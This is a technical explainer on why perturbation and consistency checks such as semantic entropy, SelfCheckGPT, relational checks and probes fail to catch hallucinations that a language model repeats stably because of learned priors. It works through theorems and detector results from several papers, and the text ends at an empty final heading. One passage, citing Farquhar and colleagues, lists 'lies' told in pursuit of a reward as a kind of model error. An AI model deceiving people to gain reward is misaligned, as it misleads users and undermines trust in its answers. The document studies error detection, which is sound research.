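# Can perturbation checks detect hallucinations rooted in strongly learned priors?

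## What are perturbation checks, and what is an error rooted in a learned prior?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Hallucinations are statements in this text that are fluent and plausible but false. A perturbation check is one way to detect them. It disturbs the model or its input, for instance by drawing the answer again, rewording the question, altering a supplied document or adding noise inside the network, and scores how much the result changes. A large change counts as a sign of error.

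Some wrong answers change easily when the question is repeated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Because the answers disagree, a reader has reason to distrust all three without looking up the real date.

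Other wrong answers give no such hint. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked a model which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They do not report how many runs gave the ACM as the answer. If all of them did, comparing the replies would not reveal the error, because they would agree just as they do when the model is right. Errors of this sort are common enough to study in bulk. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers whose meaning was repeated in all fifteen further samples.

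### What a check disturbs and what it measures

The mildest perturbation keeps the prompt the same and changes only the random sampling. A tester can also change the wording by paraphrasing the question or adding a phrase before it. In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) put various "Act as..." instructions before a question. They found that the answers stayed similar for relevant professional roles, such as medical ones, but shifted significantly for a more diverse set of roles.

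When a question comes with a document or an image, the tester can delete or replace parts of that evidence. ContextCite, which *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) counts among the methods most closely related to its own, uses many subsets of a supplied context to learn which parts a given statement depends on. Tests of this kind mostly address grounding, which is whether the supplied text supports a claim, so a claim can pass and still be false if the text is wrong.

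The most invasive checks perturb the network's embeddings (the lists of numbers into which the model converts each token), weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text). For example, *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) adds random noise to the embeddings of the question.

Perturbation checks also differ in what they measure. The coarsest measure is whether the top answer changes. The probability of that answer is a finer measure, since it can fall a long way before another answer overtakes it. Checks that use only answers or their probabilities are output-level checks. Others measure something inside the model. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) perturbs the input but scores the shift in the model's internal representations. Liew and colleagues compare gradients with and without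 the noise. A gradient describes how steeply, and in which direction, the model's loss on its own answer changes as its weights change. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial interface may not have.

Comparing one answer from before a perturbation with one from after it proves little, since two sampled answers can differ by chance. Rauba and colleagues therefore define sensitivity as the discrepancy between two whole output distributions, one from the original prompt or model and one from the perturbed version. They sample a batch of answers from each, compute how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers in the other batch, and test whether the two sets of similarities differ by more than chance. The procedure uses no reference answer, so it can detect that a perturbation changed the output distribution, but it cannot determine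 whether an answer is right. A perturbation check also infers that a sensitive answer is probably wrong, and that inference needs its own justification.

Usage of "perturbation" varies slightly. *When the Wrong Key Wins* reserves the term for changed inputs and groups repeated sampling with confidence-based methods. Changing inputs and sampling repeatedly both rely on the assumption at issue here, that instability signals error. Detectors that examine a single, unperturbed run do not rely on it. These include scores based directly on the probability of one answer, and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as correctness from the model's internal activations.

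### How disagreement became a warning sign

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) argued in *SelfCheckGPT* that facts a model has learned should recur across samples, while invented ones should diverge. If a subject appeared often in the training data, the model's next-word probabilities are concentrated. After "Lionel Messi is a", for example, it puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be nearly flat, so the sampled profession is likely to be wrong and to vary between samples.

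To test this, they had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand; 73 per cent contained some error. They then drew 20 more samples for each passage. In one variant, a language model is asked whether each sample supports a given sentence. The sentence's score is the average over the samples, counting 0 for each that supports it and 1 for each that does not. The method worked well on this material. But the argument behind it links consistency across samples to how often a claim appears in the training text, so consistency indicates truth only to the extent that the claims repeated there are true.

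Counting disagreements also runs into paraphrase: "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and agree as answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, measured the spread of meanings instead. Their method draws ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group when, given the question, each entails the other. It adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy over groups:

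SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning group c, and the sum is over all groups. When the model's provider does not expose token probabilities, a discrete version sets p(c) to the share of samples in group c.

Suppose ten samples split into groups of six, three and one. The groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten samples with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten agree, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. The formula doesn't measure correctness, so ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong.

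The grouping step can separate answers that belong together or merge answers that should be kept apart. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the same research group, OATML, describes the opposite mistake. The system merged "brain" and "central nervous system" for a question about what encephalitis inflames, even though the correct answer depends on the difference.

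Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives higher scores to more suspect answers, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones.

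A small example shows how repeated errors affect the AUROC. Take two wrong answers, one with the 6/3/1 split (entropy 0.90) and one unanimous (0), and two right answers, one with a 9/1 split (0.33) and one unanimous (0). The first wrong answer has higher entropy than both right answers. The unanimous wrong answer has lower entropy than one right answer and ties with the other. Counting the tie as half, the score is 2.5 out of 4 pairs, an AUROC of 0.625, and the unanimous error accounts for the entire shortfall. Any detector's AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test set. The average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues report for semantic entropy, over 30 combinations of model and task, includes both errors that vary across samples and errors that repeat.

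Sebastian Farquhar and his colleagues use the word "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish confabulations from three other kinds of error, which they think have different causes and need different remedies: consistent errors that a model picks up from bad training data, such as common misconceptions; "lies" in pursuit of a reward; and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

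So it would be unfair to fault semantic entropy for missing errors that its inventors excluded. They also had some evidence that confabulations were a main kind of error at the time, because a supervised classifier that could in principle catch other kinds did worse than semantic entropy on their tests. Those tests used models of the LLaMA 2 generation, and the share of errors that are confabulations may differ in later models.

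### Where learned priors come from

A learned prior is a model's preference for an answer, acquired in training, before it takes account of the evidence in the current prompt. In a grounded question, whose answer should come from a supplied text or image, the prior can compete with that evidence. In a closed-book question, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, the prior can compete with details of the question itself, such as a person's name. Most learned priors are useful. For example, one leads a model to answer "Portugal" when someone asks which country has fado as its national music. A prior-rooted error is a wrong answer caused by a learned prior.

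The simplest source of errors rooted in a learned prior is a falsehood repeated in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". Large corpora contain many factual errors, and base models (models fresh from the initial training on text) may reproduce them. Later training reduces some of these errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Training text can also mislead a model when every sentence in it is true. Many people whose surnames end in "-kov" were born in Russia. A model that has learned this pattern may give a Russian birthplace for any unfamiliar person with such a name, and will sometimes be wrong. Wang and colleagues interpret the Adve case the same way. They roughly measured the association between two terms by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. The result was 0.0785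 for "computer scientist" and the ACM, and 0.0099, about an eighth as much, for "computer scientist" and the American Academy. Adve's name had almost no overlap with either society (0.0006 and 0.0002).

They conclude that the model fell back on the link between the profession and the ACM. The figures fit that account well but do not establish it, because Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the training data and nobody retrained the model without the association to see whether the answer would change.

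The frequency of an output can by itself have a similar effect. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of causes and remedies, cites work in which models responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where local foods, drinks and names would have fitted. These outputs are more unsuitable than false, but the same bias toward common outputs would produce a falsehood wherever the rarer option is correct.

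### Errors about facts the model has barely seen

A language model can get rare facts wrong without having seen any misleading text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if its training data contains none. Their proof starts from the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones, where half of the test items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some small corrections. When facts follow no pattern, the classifier has to do badly on facts that were not in the training data. Birthdays are the standard example, with 364 wrong dates for every right one.

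For such arbitrary facts the bound takes a concrete form. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question occurs exactly once, and m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Then, with probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound includes the share s because of Alan Turing's idea that the fraction of observations seen only once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. The term δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and the frequencies in the data. With a hundred million examples, a fifth of them singletons, m = 364 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.18. Kalai and colleagues omit the corrections in their rule of thumb. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, they expect errors on at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

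The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" never errs, but it has a large δ. The usual training objective pushes δ down, because whenever δ is not zero, some simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a guess always has the better expected score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, states this point in its title.

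A model with no grounds for preferring one date should spread its probability over many, so repeated sampling reveals that it is guessing, as it did with the three birthdays. This is the favourable case for a perturbation check. The theorem does not guarantee it, though, because it bounds only how often a model errs, not whether it repeats the same error. If the specific fact is rare and a general association is strong, the association may fill the gap, and guesses that would otherwise scatter settle on one answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with Adve.

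### Stable errors and prior-rooted errors

A stable error is a wrong answer that persists under a stated perturbation, so an error can be stable by one test and unstable by another. Tan and colleagues count an error as self-consistent when fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 all match the meaning of the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. Suppose a model has only two possible one-token answers and at temperature 1 favours the wrong one by 9 to 1. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds, to 81 to 1. The chance that all fifteen samples repeat the error then rises from 21 per cent to 83 per cent, although what the model has learned is unchanged. Liew and colleagues apply a different criterion to what they call stubborn hallucinations: the output distribution must barely change when small noise is added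 to the embeddings.

Calling an error "stable" describes the model's behaviour, while calling it "prior-rooted" makes a claim about the cause. Tan and colleagues keep this distinction. They write that the causes of the errors they collected still need investigation, and suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes. Liew and colleagues define stubborn errors by behaviour, but also hypothesise that memorised noisy patterns cause them.

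Stability and origin in a learned prior do not always occur together, even in ordinary cases. If a supplied report misprints a date and the model copies it faithfully on every run, the error is stable but does not come from a learned prior. A learned association might lead a model to answer "the ACM" in six runs out of ten, while the other four runs give the right society. That error would be rooted in a prior, but its semantic entropy of 0.67 nats would make it easy to flag. An answer with both properties can also be true, as the fado answer is.

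We can determine whether an answer is stable by rerunning the model under the stated perturbation, and whether it is false by checking it against a trusted reference. The cause of an error is harder to establish, because many different training histories could produce the same answer. The most direct test is to control the training itself, as Wang and colleagues do with invented people whose surnames predict their attributes to a chosen degree. Researchers can then compare models that differ only in the strength of that link.

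## Why can a check that looks for change miss a stable wrong answer?

For each answer, a perturbation check records how the model responded, such as ten resampled answers or the fall in the answer's probability after a rewording. The detector uses only that record. If right and wrong answers produce each possible record equally often, no rule applied to the records can identify the wrong answers better than guessing.

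A short calculation covers the case where the frequencies are close but not equal. Let W be the distribution of records for wrong answers and R the distribution for right ones. A detector flags some set A of records, so its detection rate is W(A) and its false-alarm rate is R(A). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set. Therefore

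detection rate − false-alarm rate = W(A) − R(A) ≤ TV(W, R)

If the distance is 0.2, a detector that catches 60 per cent of errors must also flag at least 40 per cent of right answers. Training a neural network on the records does not avoid this limit, because its output is still a function of the record. The bound also limits the AUROC at distance d to 1 − (1 − d)²/2, which is 0.68 for d = 0.2 and 0.5 for d = 0.

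In practice only some errors are stable. Suppose a share q of the wrong answers respond to perturbation exactly as right answers do, and the detector separates all the others perfectly. The detector will rank a stable error as more suspect than a right answer half the time, and will rank every other error correctly, so the AUROC is 1 − q/2. If 40 per cent of errors are stable, no output-level check can score above 0.8 on that test set.

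This argument applies whatever makes the answer stable. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a case that need not involve a learned prior. It tested a gate that withholds poorly supported answers, using signals such as agreement between samples and stability under paraphrase. When the source material contradicted itself, models consistently answered in line with one side. Both signals were high, as they would be for a well-supported answer. The paper proposes checking the source for contradictions independently of the model's answer. This would provide information that no reanalysis of the agreement signals could.

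### A two-answer example

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question and prefers the wrong one. If the margin m is the log-odds of the wrong answer over the other, the model gives the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−m). At a margin of 6, that probability is 0.9975, so ten independent samples are all wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

Now suppose a rewording cuts the margin to 4. The odds fall from about 403 to 1 to about 55 to 1, but the probability falls only to 0.982, and ten samples still all match 83 per cent of the time. A tester who draws ten answers before the rewording and ten after will get twenty identical answers 81 per cent of the time.

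| Margin | Probability of the preferred answer | Chance that ten samples all give it | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9975 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 83% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 28% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.69 |

The probability hardly moves because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is nearly flat at its ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6. The same small shift in log-odds therefore changes the probability about a hundred times less for the strongly favored answer.

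More samples would reveal the change. At a margin of 4, a hundred draws include at least one dissenting answer 84 per cent of the time, and a tester who can read the probabilities doesn't need to sample. But a right answer whose margin falls from 6 to 4 produces the same numbers in every column, so a better estimate of the margin doesn't help the tester determine whether the answer is true.

Sampling can also hide a real difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose every right answer has a margin of 6 and every wrong answer a margin of 4. A detector with access to the margins would separate them perfectly. With ten samples, some dissent appears for 16.6 per cent of wrong answers and 2.4 per cent of right ones. The total variation distance between the two sets of records is therefore 14.2 points, and the AUROC is only 0.57. If 30 per cent of all answers are wrong, ten unanimous samples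 lower the chance of an error from 30 to 27 per cent. A larger sample would help a great deal here, but it would be useless if right and wrong answers had the same margins.

### Consistency and correctness in tests of real models

Only testing can show whether right and wrong answers respond alike to a changed prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in many prompt variants, such as with the options reordered. They call a question prompt-agnostic for a model if two randomly chosen variants lead to the same choice at least 80 per cent of the time. In one medical question about a pregnant woman, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, every time they shuffled the options. The base model, Llama3-8B, also chose tetracycline on the original prompt, but switched when the options were reordered.

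They then computed four detection scores: perplexity, entropy, a surprisal measure and a variant of SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and those of prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. With three benchmarks and four scores, there were twelve tests of each kind. The difference between prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers was significant at the 5 per cent level in eleven of the twelve tests, while the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in six.

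None of those six was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, where most errors were prompt-agnostic. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark where far more of the errors varied with the prompt, three of the four scores distinguished right from wrong. This is the pattern to expect if the scores respond to margins and the margins track truth on only some material.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness. This somewhat overstates their results, because correctness also made a significant difference in half of the tests. They also note that comparing averages may understate how well a score sorts individual answers. They tested small models that are now old, from GPT-J to Llama 3, so the proportions may not carry over to current systems.

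### Errors that all related answers share

Testers often ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, two rewordings of a question should get the same answer, and a question about twice the quantity should get twice the number. *Relational Response Fields* (Song, 2026) gives a general theorem about such checks.

Song converts each answer into a number or a vector, z₁, z₂ and so on. Each relation takes the form zⱼ = T zᵢ, where T is a known linear map. For a rewording, T leaves the answer unchanged, and for a change of units, it multiplies the answer by a constant. The operator D computes all the violations, zⱼ − T zᵢ, so Dz = 0 means that the answers are consistent. The kernel of D is the set of changes h for which Dh = 0, meaning they can be made to the answers without creating any new disagreement.

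The "consistency blindness" theorem concerns any procedure whose only input is Dz. If h is in the kernel, then D(z + h) = Dz + Dh = Dz. The procedure gets the same input from z as from z + h, so it cannot be correct about both. Song extends this to procedures that use randomness, whose outputs must have the same distribution in the two cases, and then puts a size on the damage. For any estimate u, the triangle inequality gives

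‖h‖ ≤ ‖u − z‖ + ‖u − (z + h)‖

The two errors add up to at least the size of h, even after averaging over the procedure's random choices. So in one of the two cases, the expected error is at least half the size of h.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and a model answers 1937 to two wordings of the same question. Both answers are five years late, so h is (5, 5), but the difference between them is 0. The difference would also be 0 if both answers were 1932, so a procedure that uses only the difference can't distinguish (1932, 1932) from (1937, 1937). Its best single estimate for both cases is 1934.5, which is off by two and a half years in each.

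A real detector usually has the answers as well as the differences between them, but this helps less than one might hope. If the model answers 1937 twice, the bridge could have opened in 1937, or it could have opened in 1932 and both answers are five years off. Only information from outside these answers can make one year more plausible than the other.

Consistency checks work against isolated errors. If three rewordings of a question yield 1932, a fourth yields 1937, and at most one answer is wrong, then 1937 must be wrong. If two of the four may be wrong and the answers split evenly, either pair could be the wrong one. Without outside help, n rewordings can identify any k wrong answers only when n is greater than 2k, so that the wrong answers are certain to be a minority. A strongly learned prior can put the same error into all n answers, in which case more rewordings only repeat it.

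Song confirmed the algebra in simulation. After a shift within the kernel, the total disagreement was 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, although the simulated answers were 0.877 away from the truth. The simulation used artificial vectors, so it tests the theorem but does not measure how often language models make shared errors.

### What an outside anchor adds

Song uses the term "anchor" for information that does not come from the model's answers, such as a trusted label, the result of running a program, or the result of substituting a proposed solution back into its equation. For the bridge, a tester might look up the date in an archive and compare it with the answer to the first wording. The shared error (5, 5) still produces no disagreement between the answers, but the first answer differs from the archive's date by 5. This one lookup exposes both errors, because the relation ties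 the second answer to the first.

Let A be the operator for the anchors. Song measures how well relations and anchors together reveal errors by

γₖ = the smallest value of √(‖Dh‖² + ‖Ah‖²) / ‖h‖

over all nonzero changes h that affect at most 2k answers. The limit is 2k because two rival explanations with k errors each can differ in as many as 2k places. Every pattern of up to k errors is identifiable exactly when γₖ is above zero. In the bridge example, γ₁ is 0 without the lookup and about 0.62 with it. If the measurements contain noise of size at most ε, any estimate with at most k errors that fits them to within ε lies within 2ε/γₖ of the truth. No method can improve on this dependence on γₖ by more than a constant factor.

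An anchor helps only with the questions it is connected to. In a simulation with six separate pairs of questions, γ₁ stayed at 0 until every pair had its own anchor, then rose to 0.524. In another test, repeating existing relations up to sixteen times left the corresponding value at 0.309, because Song weights exact copies so that together they count as one. Asking the model to criticise its own answer does not supply an anchor either, since the criticism may contain the same misconception. A biased anchor leads the correction towards the wrong value, however large γₖ is.

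Song also tested the methods on small language models, using 128 arithmetic items and 64 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage correct for three cases. "Best possible" is the share of items with at least one correct candidate answer.

| Model and task | First answer | Majority of samples | Majority across related questions | Choice by outside check | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
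| Qwen2.5-0.5B, code | 31.2 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, mathematics | 37.5 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

The methods used different numbers of queries, so small gaps between their results mean little. Still, voting doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on code and slightly lowered that of Phi-3-mini on mathematics. When Phi-3-mini's first answer to an arithmetic problem was wrong, none of its other candidate answers was right, so no way of choosing among them could have helped.

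In another experiment, Song took real model errors and placed exactly one wrong answer among three right ones. Across many designs, recovery tended to be easier when γ₁ was higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. This supports using γₖ to measure the difficulty of isolated errors. The experiment excluded, by design, the case where all four answers are wrong in the same way.

### From linear relations to real answers

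Most answers are not vectors, so Song needs a parser to turn text into numbers, and the parser can merge answers that differ in meaning or separate answers that agree. Equality, rescaling and picking out one part of an answer are linear relations, but logical conjunction is nonlinear, and a program's output can jump when a single character changes.

For relations that are smooth but nonlinear, Song proves a local version that replaces D and A with a matrix J of derivatives, taken at the true answers. If L bounds the curvature of the relations and γₖ(J) is greater than Lr/2, then every error up to size r that affects at most 2k answers leaves some trace, but larger errors may leave none. For example, sin z has a slope of 1 at zero, so a small error there is visible, but an error of exactly π is invisible because sin π is also 0.

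The negative result still holds despite these complications. Its proof needs only that two situations give the procedure the same input, which can happen with names and sentences as well as vectors. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the "half the size" bound becomes a bound on probabilities. Suppose the truth is "the ACM" in one situation and "the American Academy" in the other, and both produce the same record. The procedure then has the same probability of naming the ACM in both situations, and the same probability of naming the Academy. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so its error rates in the two situations add up to at least 1, and it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The guarantee that relations and anchors can recover the truth does depend on linearity, or on the errors being small.

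### Why sensitivity is evidence in one direction only

When a perturbation should make no difference, as with a faithful rewording, a change in the probability the model gives an answer proves that there is an error. For example, if the probability is 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, at least one of these must be off by 0.2 or more, whatever the right probability is. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the change. When nothing changes, this lower limit is zero, which is compatible with a perfect answer but also with a false answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.9975 under both wordings.

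Even a large change shows only that some probability is wrong. The model's preferred answer may still be true, with the model merely unsure of it. If the perturbation carries real information, a change doesn't even show that a probability is wrong. For example, if someone is asked for the capital of Georgia and hears another person answer "Atlanta" first, they learn which Georgia is meant and have good reason to switch their answer from Tbilisi.

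For a lack of change to certify an answer, further conditions have to hold. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, state one set of them precisely. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, for instance from two experts. While predicting the second answer, the model may look at the first. If it already knows how experts answer the question, the first answer tells it nothing new. If it does not, looking improves its prediction. They measure the effect by comparing the probability of an answer y before and after the model sees y as the first expert's reply:

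C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y seen)

Suppose a model assigns a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads. If the model has learned that the coin is fair, seeing one head doesn't change that probability, and C is 1. If it has learned only that the coin always lands the same way, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 1, and C is 0.5.

A model is calibrated on pairs if, over all the questions it treats alike, pairs of answers occur as often as it predicts. Johnson and colleagues prove that such a model gives "statistical hallucinations", which are responses the experts would never give, at a rate of at most 1 minus the average C. For the coin that always lands the same way, the bound is 0.5, which is how often a guess of heads would be wrong.

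A strongly held answer gets the certificate almost automatically. The probability in the denominator cannot exceed 1, so C is never smaller than p(y). An answer with probability 0.9975 therefore has a C of at least 0.9975 and a calculated risk of at most 0.25 per cent. If the answer is a common misconception that the experts would reject, this figure is badly wrong, because the theorem requires a calibrated model and this one was not calibrated.

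Two more conditions apply. First, the reference is the process that supplied the training answers, so a falsehood that this process sometimes produces is not a statistical hallucination. Second, test questions must be selected using only the model's outputs. A benchmark that picks questions because people get them wrong breaks this condition, since the bound holds on average over a group of questions and the benchmark selects the worst part of the group.

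Johnson and colleagues tested the method by training a small transformer (19 million parameters) to generate statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. Of its statements about the first 3,000 digits, the share that were false was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Some statements had a C above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed ones had a C of about 10,000. All the training statements were true, so this model could not have learned a falsehood from its data. An ordinary chatbot is not trained on pairs, and its response to seeing an answer repeated in the prompt may reflect a tendency to agree more than what it learned in training.

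### When stability has to predict truth

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, make the dependence on stability explicit in an error bound. Their method adds noise to a reasoning model's internal state just before it writes its final answer. The stability score α is the probability that the answer stays the same. They train a small mapping of the model's internal states so that states which keep the answer lie close together and states which change it lie further away. For a probe trained on the result, they prove that

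error rate ≤ e_α + B(1 − η) + ε

Here η is the probability that, under the mapping, a state that keeps the answer is closer to the original than a state that changes it. The constant B limits how many answers have a stability score near the threshold, and ε allows for the limits of the probe. e_α is the lowest error rate that any threshold on the stability score could achieve. Their training improves η but does not affect e_α, which depends on the model and the questions.

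Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, and a third of those errors have the same spread of stability scores as the right answers. Every threshold that accepts the right answers also accepts these errors, so e_α is at least 0.10 however well the rest of the method works. A stronger false prior makes more errors stable and raises e_α.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A threshold on stability alone classified 80.7 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers correctly, which they take as evidence that e_α can be small in practice. This figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of problems the model solved, because a rule that accepts every answer would score that same share. Grade-school mathematics problems are also unlikely to involve popular misconceptions.

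### What entropy assumes

Low semantic entropy means that an answer is probably true only under similar assumptions. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) names two: the model has seen all possible responses, so that its training distribution matches the real world, and it has fitted that distribution without bias. If both held, a probability of 0.99 would be justified, and low entropy would indicate a well-founded answer. The paper observes that neither holds.

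Entropy measures only how likely the model's possible answers are relative to one another. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions for which all samples had the same meaning. On such questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 50 per cent in all four combinations of model and dataset that they tested, because unanimous samples always score 0.

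A detector doesn't have to satisfy the two assumptions to be useful, though. An AUROC above 0.5 requires only that wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. In the same experiments, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 69.6 and 77.4 per cent over all questions, including those where the samples disagreed. The assumptions matter when someone treats low entropy as a guarantee that a particular answer is right.

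Ma and colleagues look for the missing information in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 4 produce the same probabilities as logits of 20 and 14, because both pairs differ by 6, so two answers can match in every output probability and still differ inside the network. Liew and colleagues, who also criticise semantic entropy for relying on disagreement, use gradients for the same reason. Experiments have to establish whether these internal differences indicate that an answer is true, because internal measurements can't separate right answers from wrong ones either if both produce the same measurements.

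### Which assumption a strong prior breaks

| Result | What must hold for stability to indicate truth | How a strong false prior breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation bound | Right and wrong answers respond differently to the perturbation | Wrong answers have margins as large as those of right ones |
| Song: consistency blindness | Wrong answers are a minority of the related answers, or an anchor reaches them | The same error appears under every wording, and no anchor is present |
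| Johnson and colleagues: pairs of answers | The model is calibrated on independent pairs from a truthful source | The model is confident where it should not be, or the source repeats the falsehood |
| Zhang and colleagues: error bound | Stability predicts truth, so e_α is small | False answers survive the noise and e_α rises |
| Ma and colleagues: entropy | The training distribution matches the world, and the model fits it without bias | A misconception in the text breaks the match; a general association that overrides a correctly stated rare fact breaks the fit |

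## How well do detectors find the wrong answers a model keeps repeating?

The formal results don't show how many errors are stable or how badly real detectors do on them. Tan and colleagues measured both on SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. They used their test of fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 to separate errors that repeat from errors that vary. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, marked the answers against a reference, and a manual review of 300 marks found one disagreement.

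For each model and dataset they built two test sets, one containing only repeated errors and the other only varying errors. Both sets have the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so a detector that needs training gets equally many examples from each. They ran four kinds of detector:

- Token probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when someone shows it its own answer and asks whether it is true.
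- Semantic entropy uses ten samples at temperature 0.5.
- The probe is a small neural network that reads the model's activations at the last token. They trained it either on the dataset they tested it on or on the other one.

The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Detector | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
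| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting errors that repeat. Two Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model gave similar results. Across all four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors, while the probe trained on the same dataset scored between 0.75 and 0.86.

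### How much of the drop is built in

Semantic entropy performs so poorly on these errors largely because of how Tan and colleagues chose them. If fifteen samples all agree, ten samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too, and the entropy will be 0. If every repeated error scored exactly 0, each would tie with the right answers that also score 0 and rank below all the others. The AUROC would then be half the share of right answers that score 0, so it could not exceed 0.5, whatever the model or questions. Two of the eight measured values are slightly above 0.5, so at least a few of the errors must have scored above 0.

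The selection also raises semantic entropy's score on the other test set, where every error has already produced some disagreement. A user would encounter both kinds of error. AUROC is an average over pairs of wrong and right answers, so the score on a mixture is a weighted average of the two scores, provided the right answers in the two sets are comparable. If 40 per cent of Llama's errors on SciQ were repeated ones, semantic entropy would score about 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.71.

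The probe's AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.14 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 0.08 to 0.18 when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Selecting for repeated errors does not guarantee this drop, because a probe uses a single run and does not measure whether other samples agree. One plausible explanation is that probes partly detect uncertainty, which repeated errors lack, but the experiment does not test this. Adding a probe on a second model recovered some of the loss.

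### The trend with model size

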